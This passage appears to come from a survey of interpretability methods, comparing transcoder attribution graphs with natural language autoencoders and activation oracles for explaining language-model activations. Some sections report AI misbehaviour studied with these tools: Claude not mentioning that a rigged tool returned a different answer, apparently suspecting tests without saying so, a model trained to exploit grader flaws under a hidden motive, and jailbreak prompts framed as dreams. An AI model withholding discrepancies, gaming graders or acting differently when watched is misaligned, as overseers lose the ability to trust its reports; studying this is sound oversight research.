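Even a transcoder with no errors could mislead researchers, since two different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Šekrst and Geld argue that if researchers judge a transcoder only by whether its outputs match, they can't tell whether its readable parts correspond to anything in the original network.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple example. The original network calculates the absolute value of every number in its input, using two units per number:

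$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, as 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognises **p** and produces the whole output at once:

$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

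With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for instance, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1 for the input **p**, so the feature correctly outputs **p**. This takes one active feature instead of three, and the training rewards using fewer features. But if the first number drops to 0.9, the right output begins (0.9, 1, 1), while this feature by itself gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The original network handles each number separately and has memorised nothing, so the label "recognises **p**" would be correct for the transcoder's feature but would misdescribe the network.

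Olah points out that transcoders have to match the network after every layer, which limits how much their mechanisms can differ from the network's. This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder can replace these steps with direct connections from the input and still produce the right output.

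The way Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders seems to encourage such shortcuts. The penalty for using a feature depends on the length of its output vectors joined into one long vector. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is at most twice the penalty for writing to one. A missing middle step in a graph from such a transcoder is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. A middle step that does appear, such as Texas, is more credible because it appeared even though the training seems to favor shortcuts.

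The main reply to the objection is that researchers intervene on the original model. As Šekrst and Geld note, Claude itself answered "Sacramento" after the swap. If the transcoder had badly misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in such tests. But the features researchers change still come from the transcoder. The swap shows that adding a certain vector makes Claude behave as if the state were California, though Claude may not normally divide the computation into the same parts.

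Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs and stand-in model predict the effects of changes to the original model. The influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means the predicted direction accounts for roughly 64% of the squared size of the real change. The differences grew quickly over further layers, and the predicted sizes became especially unreliable. The tests in their case studies were easier to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layers where the effect was largest.

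To test transcoders without relying on selected interventions, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated how each output of an MLP responds to a small change in each input and compared these responses with the transcoder's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that closely match single neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

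They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of a million features, about 22,000 had a close match in the second transcoder, and these accounted for 13.7% of all feature activity. Most of the labels for such a transcoder would therefore describe features that another training run might not find. Two transcoders could still represent the same computation with different features, so a feature found in only one of them is not necessarily false. But the low similarity to the MLP makes it harder to argue that such features are part of the original mechanism.

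This result is worrying but has limits. Olah expects even a good transcoder to match imperfectly on this kind of test. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, a small change will produce many side effects that the transcoder need not reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes, mostly in per-layer transcoders, whereas replacing Texas with California is a large change. The features that match neurons did well in a larger intervention on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the contributions of a few of them lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

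*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another check. Researchers can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all while giving each replacement the inputs its MLP receives in the original model, or replace them all and let errors build up. Replacements that copied every MLP exactly would give similar results in all three cases. Large differences would show that the replacements work only on inputs close to their training inputs.

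People still often argue that a replacement model can be trusted because its outputs match the original model's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuits for extracting information in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It concludes that the transcoders can't be the reason, because the replacement model produced the same most likely token as the original in 98.7% of cases. This high agreement makes large errors unlikely on those prompts, but a transcoder could still reach the same token by a shortcut and so hide the circuit.

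### Labels too coarse for the task

Even when a feature survives all these steps, its label can leave out its role in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, so labelling all the features "say during" would hide what distinguishes them.

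Addition is a good test because researchers already know part of the mechanism. One path in the network works out the last digit exactly, while another estimates the rough size of the sum. The network also needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits, such as the one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A feature that only adds up a contribution from each number, and becomes active when the total is above a threshold, can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the contributions in the second pair of sums have the same total as those in the first.

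Patel and colleagues applied their method of grouping features by label to about 200 addition prompts in Gemma 2 2B. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups.

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

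Two of the groups were called "year digits" and "digits and currency". These names probably fit the web text that the labels came from, where numbers are often dates or prices. A reader of an explanation built from them would learn only that the input contained some digits and a plus sign and that the model then produced a number.

The groups nevertheless scored well. In a sample of 20 graphs, a judge picked the right feature out of ten 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. Guessing would score 10% and 50%. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the mechanism.

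The features may still contain the missing structure. More specific labels, such as ADAG's "correct even operand sums", came from studying neurons on addition prompts, so labels based on the task would probably help. For most tasks, though, nobody can list every input. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to be a worse problem for something like refusal, where dozens of features may differ only in degree.

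## Is it better to describe a whole internal state at once?

Most of the methods described so far divide an activation into features and label each one, so the explanation leaves out anything the features miss. Since late 2025, several teams have instead trained language models to describe a whole activation vector in plain language. This is similar to training a model to describe a single feature direction, except that the input is everything the network represents at one position in the text.

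### From a vector to text and back

The best-known version is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training has five steps:

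1. A program runs the model under study on ordinary text and records activations from one layer.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises the text before each recorded position, listing what a model would need to have in mind to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
3. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each new activation, with no summary to imitate.
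4. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the program measures how far this vector is from the original.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with small errors more likely, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

The error and the usual score are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

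where **h** is the activation scaled to length 1, *z* is the description, *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction and **h̄** is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the descriptions explain 70% of the variance. The summaries in step 2 bring the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and the full training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

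A description can have a low error without being readable. In early experiments without step 2, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style it learned from the summaries. Paraphrasing finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

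Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can determine what a reader learns. In one test on a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the motive, while descriptions from the later layer mentioned only some of the habits it caused.

### A rigged calculation

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

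The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that earlier answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem. Claude's final answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

The graph is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from. But some descriptions also referred to deception, and the graph doesn't test that. These references appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Claude registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This interpretation is reasonable, but it has much less support than the account of where 491 came from.

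In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one transcript before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The main advantage of a method that describes an activation without a specific question is that researchers don't have to think of the right question in advance, which would have been hard here.

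### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles do need a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read a prompt with activations in place of some of the words, then answer a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They used about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about instructions hidden from the oracle, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activation.

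The oracles also worked on models they had not been trained on. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On three of four such tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses when it can't determine the answer. The question can also suggest the answer, since an oracle asked about Russian may answer yes because yes is plausible. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. This can't explain correct answers about the secret words, which never appeared in the text, but it makes many other correct answers hard to interpret.

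In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to reduce the activation at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A language model, the decoder, then answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to keep concepts that are useful for many questions.

The researchers tested the method on prompts that trick Llama 3.1 8B into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, while no other method reached 30%. With a different disguise, the decoder did more than three times better without the 16-concept limit, so a list that short can leave out the information needed to identify the request.

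### Identifying a state without explaining it

One apparent advantage of a natural language autoencoder over these methods is that it tests every description by checking whether a reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only in a limited sense that the description contained the right information. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the model's state, and a text can do that without correctly describing what the state does.

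A description might claim both that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Because the score depends on how close that vector is to the original, a description containing a false claim can score as well as an accurate one.

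In their other example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovers only Texas from either phrase, both phrases get the same score, but only the first gives the reader a clue about how the model got from the question to "Austin".

One reply is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of Claude's activation, changed related words to match, and reconstructed a vector from each version of the description. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the activation, Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

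Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify something that affects the output. But they point out that the evidence for this comes from the steering, and that words that identified the same state but misdescribed it would have had an equally high reconstruction score. So a claim about what a state does needs its own experiment. They suggest editing the claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

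The argument shows only that a good score doesn't prove the descriptions true; they may still be true. Feature labels have a similar weakness, since a label can correctly predict where a feature is active and still be wrong about its role. But a false claim about where a feature is active will usually fail a detection test, whereas a false claim in a long description may barely lower the description's score.

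*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a verbaliser swapped "Texas" and "Ohio" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a person would read "Ohio" whenever the internal state represented Texas, and vice versa. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't rule out such a swap.

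The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, imagine an activation that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities but doesn't improve the best single guess. Guessing "right" then gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, and the average of 2 is the same as without the description. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that rewards such information, and in their tests it slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

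### How much do the descriptions get wrong?

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, and many are wrong. Lek and colleagues took descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and had a language model split them into separate claims. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For one text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the verbaliser correctly wrote that someone's real name was coming up, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell as possibilities.

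The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. This score seems to depend on the general subject, which is often right even when the details are invented. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false alternatives one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher.

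More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and then made false versions by changing one or two details. Another model chose between them using only the verbaliser's description. The score measures how much the description helped:

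$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the right description} - \text{accuracy with another conversation's}}{1 - \text{accuracy with another conversation's}}$$

The gain was 12% for one of the two models studied and about 25% for the other, compared with at least 92% for a reader who had the conversation itself. Readers did much better at telling which conversation an account was about. The activation came from a single token near the end, so it may not have contained some of the details. Dingeto's results support this, since a simple probe also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general subject.

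Missing information can't explain every failure. Denamganaï also gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This omission is more worrying than an invented name because it concerns the model's own processing, and a reader can't tell from the conversation alone whether the hint caused the answer.

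The developers give similar warnings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and confirming findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Invented details about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented details about the text, which readers can easily check by rereading it.

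Šekrst and Geld reply that independent confirmation is hardest to get in the cases that matter most. For example, the descriptions suggest that Claude often suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer such descriptions when they made the tests more realistic, as expected if the descriptions were right. But Šekrst and Geld note that the result would be the same if the state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. The experiment is better evidence that some relevant state exists than that the state is a belief.

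Some of these problems may be temporary. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using this reward throughout made the text vague. Long training also made the descriptions less useful for some tasks, such as dating a piece of prose, while reconstruction went on improving. One would expect this gap between score and usefulness from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

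### Comparing the two approaches

| | Labels combined in a graph | Description of a whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can check separately | Each label, contribution and connection | Claims about the text; claims about processing need a new experiment |
| Links between parts | A strength and a sign for each connection | None |
| Main costs | Training transcoders and building a graph for each prompt | Training two language models and writing about 500 tokens per activation |
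| Typical failures | Narrow or coarse labels, and influence that passes through error terms | Invented details in fluent text |

Labels have the clearer advantage for explaining why a model produced a particular output, because they come with connections. At the last word of the Dallas prompt, a verbaliser might mention Texas, capitals and Austin, but a reader couldn't tell whether Texas led to "Austin" or whether both came separately from "Dallas". The reader also couldn't trace a sentence in the description back to a part of the activation. With labels, a critic can reject one and keep the rest, and Arora and colleagues score the inputs and outputs of each group separately.

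When a transcoder can't account for part of an activation, the graph includes an error term of a known size. A verbaliser's description has no equivalent. The share of variance explained is an average over the whole vector, so it doesn't show which parts of the text are wrong, and those parts read as smoothly as the rest.

Whole-state descriptions have been better at revealing the unexpected. In one test, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A language-model agent then tried to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits,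 including adding chocolate, but not the motive.

The success rate is still low, and the verbaliser's origin complicates the comparison. It started as a copy of the trained model and already had some knowledge of the motive in its weights, so some of what it wrote may have come from there and not from the activation. Bazzani and Mossing's results are harder to explain this way. Their verbaliser also started as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3 8B, but Qwen was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from the descriptions than from the essay itself. The descriptions apparently made usable some information that Qwen represents but doesn't normally output.

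The compute required depends on how many activations one wants to read. The main training stage of an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours. A trained autoencoder can describe a few positions quickly, probably with less compute than building a graph, but a prompt of ten tokens already produces about 5,000 tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Graphs are limited to much shorter prompts. Developers can at least use one trained autoencoder for several models, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of its original model.

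### Using both together

The two approaches can work together. In the rigged calculation, descriptions suggested an explanation, which researchers then tested with a graph. Huang and colleagues combined the approaches within one system. They asked their decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. About half the time the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability, although Llama itself usually cited the user's safety. They then looked up the labels of the active concepts, and in 48 of 50 cases found one that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

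This is weaker support than it sounds, because the label begins with "tokens like '.'", and a concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any prompt. Comparing the 50 requests with harmless ones would show whether the legal part of the label matters. Another of their cases is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what the model was considering. Concepts related to dates were active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, so an intervention supports both the decoder's answer and the concept labels.

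Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B to label individual sparse autoencoder latents. They gave it the latents' vectors, which it had not been trained to read, and some of the resulting labels matched the text that activated the latent. They also scored existing labels by their similarity to the verbaliser's text, which worked moderately well. When they instead gave a label to the reconstructor and compared its output with the latent's vector, the score was almost always very low. They describe these trials as unscientific and don't know why the method sometimes works.
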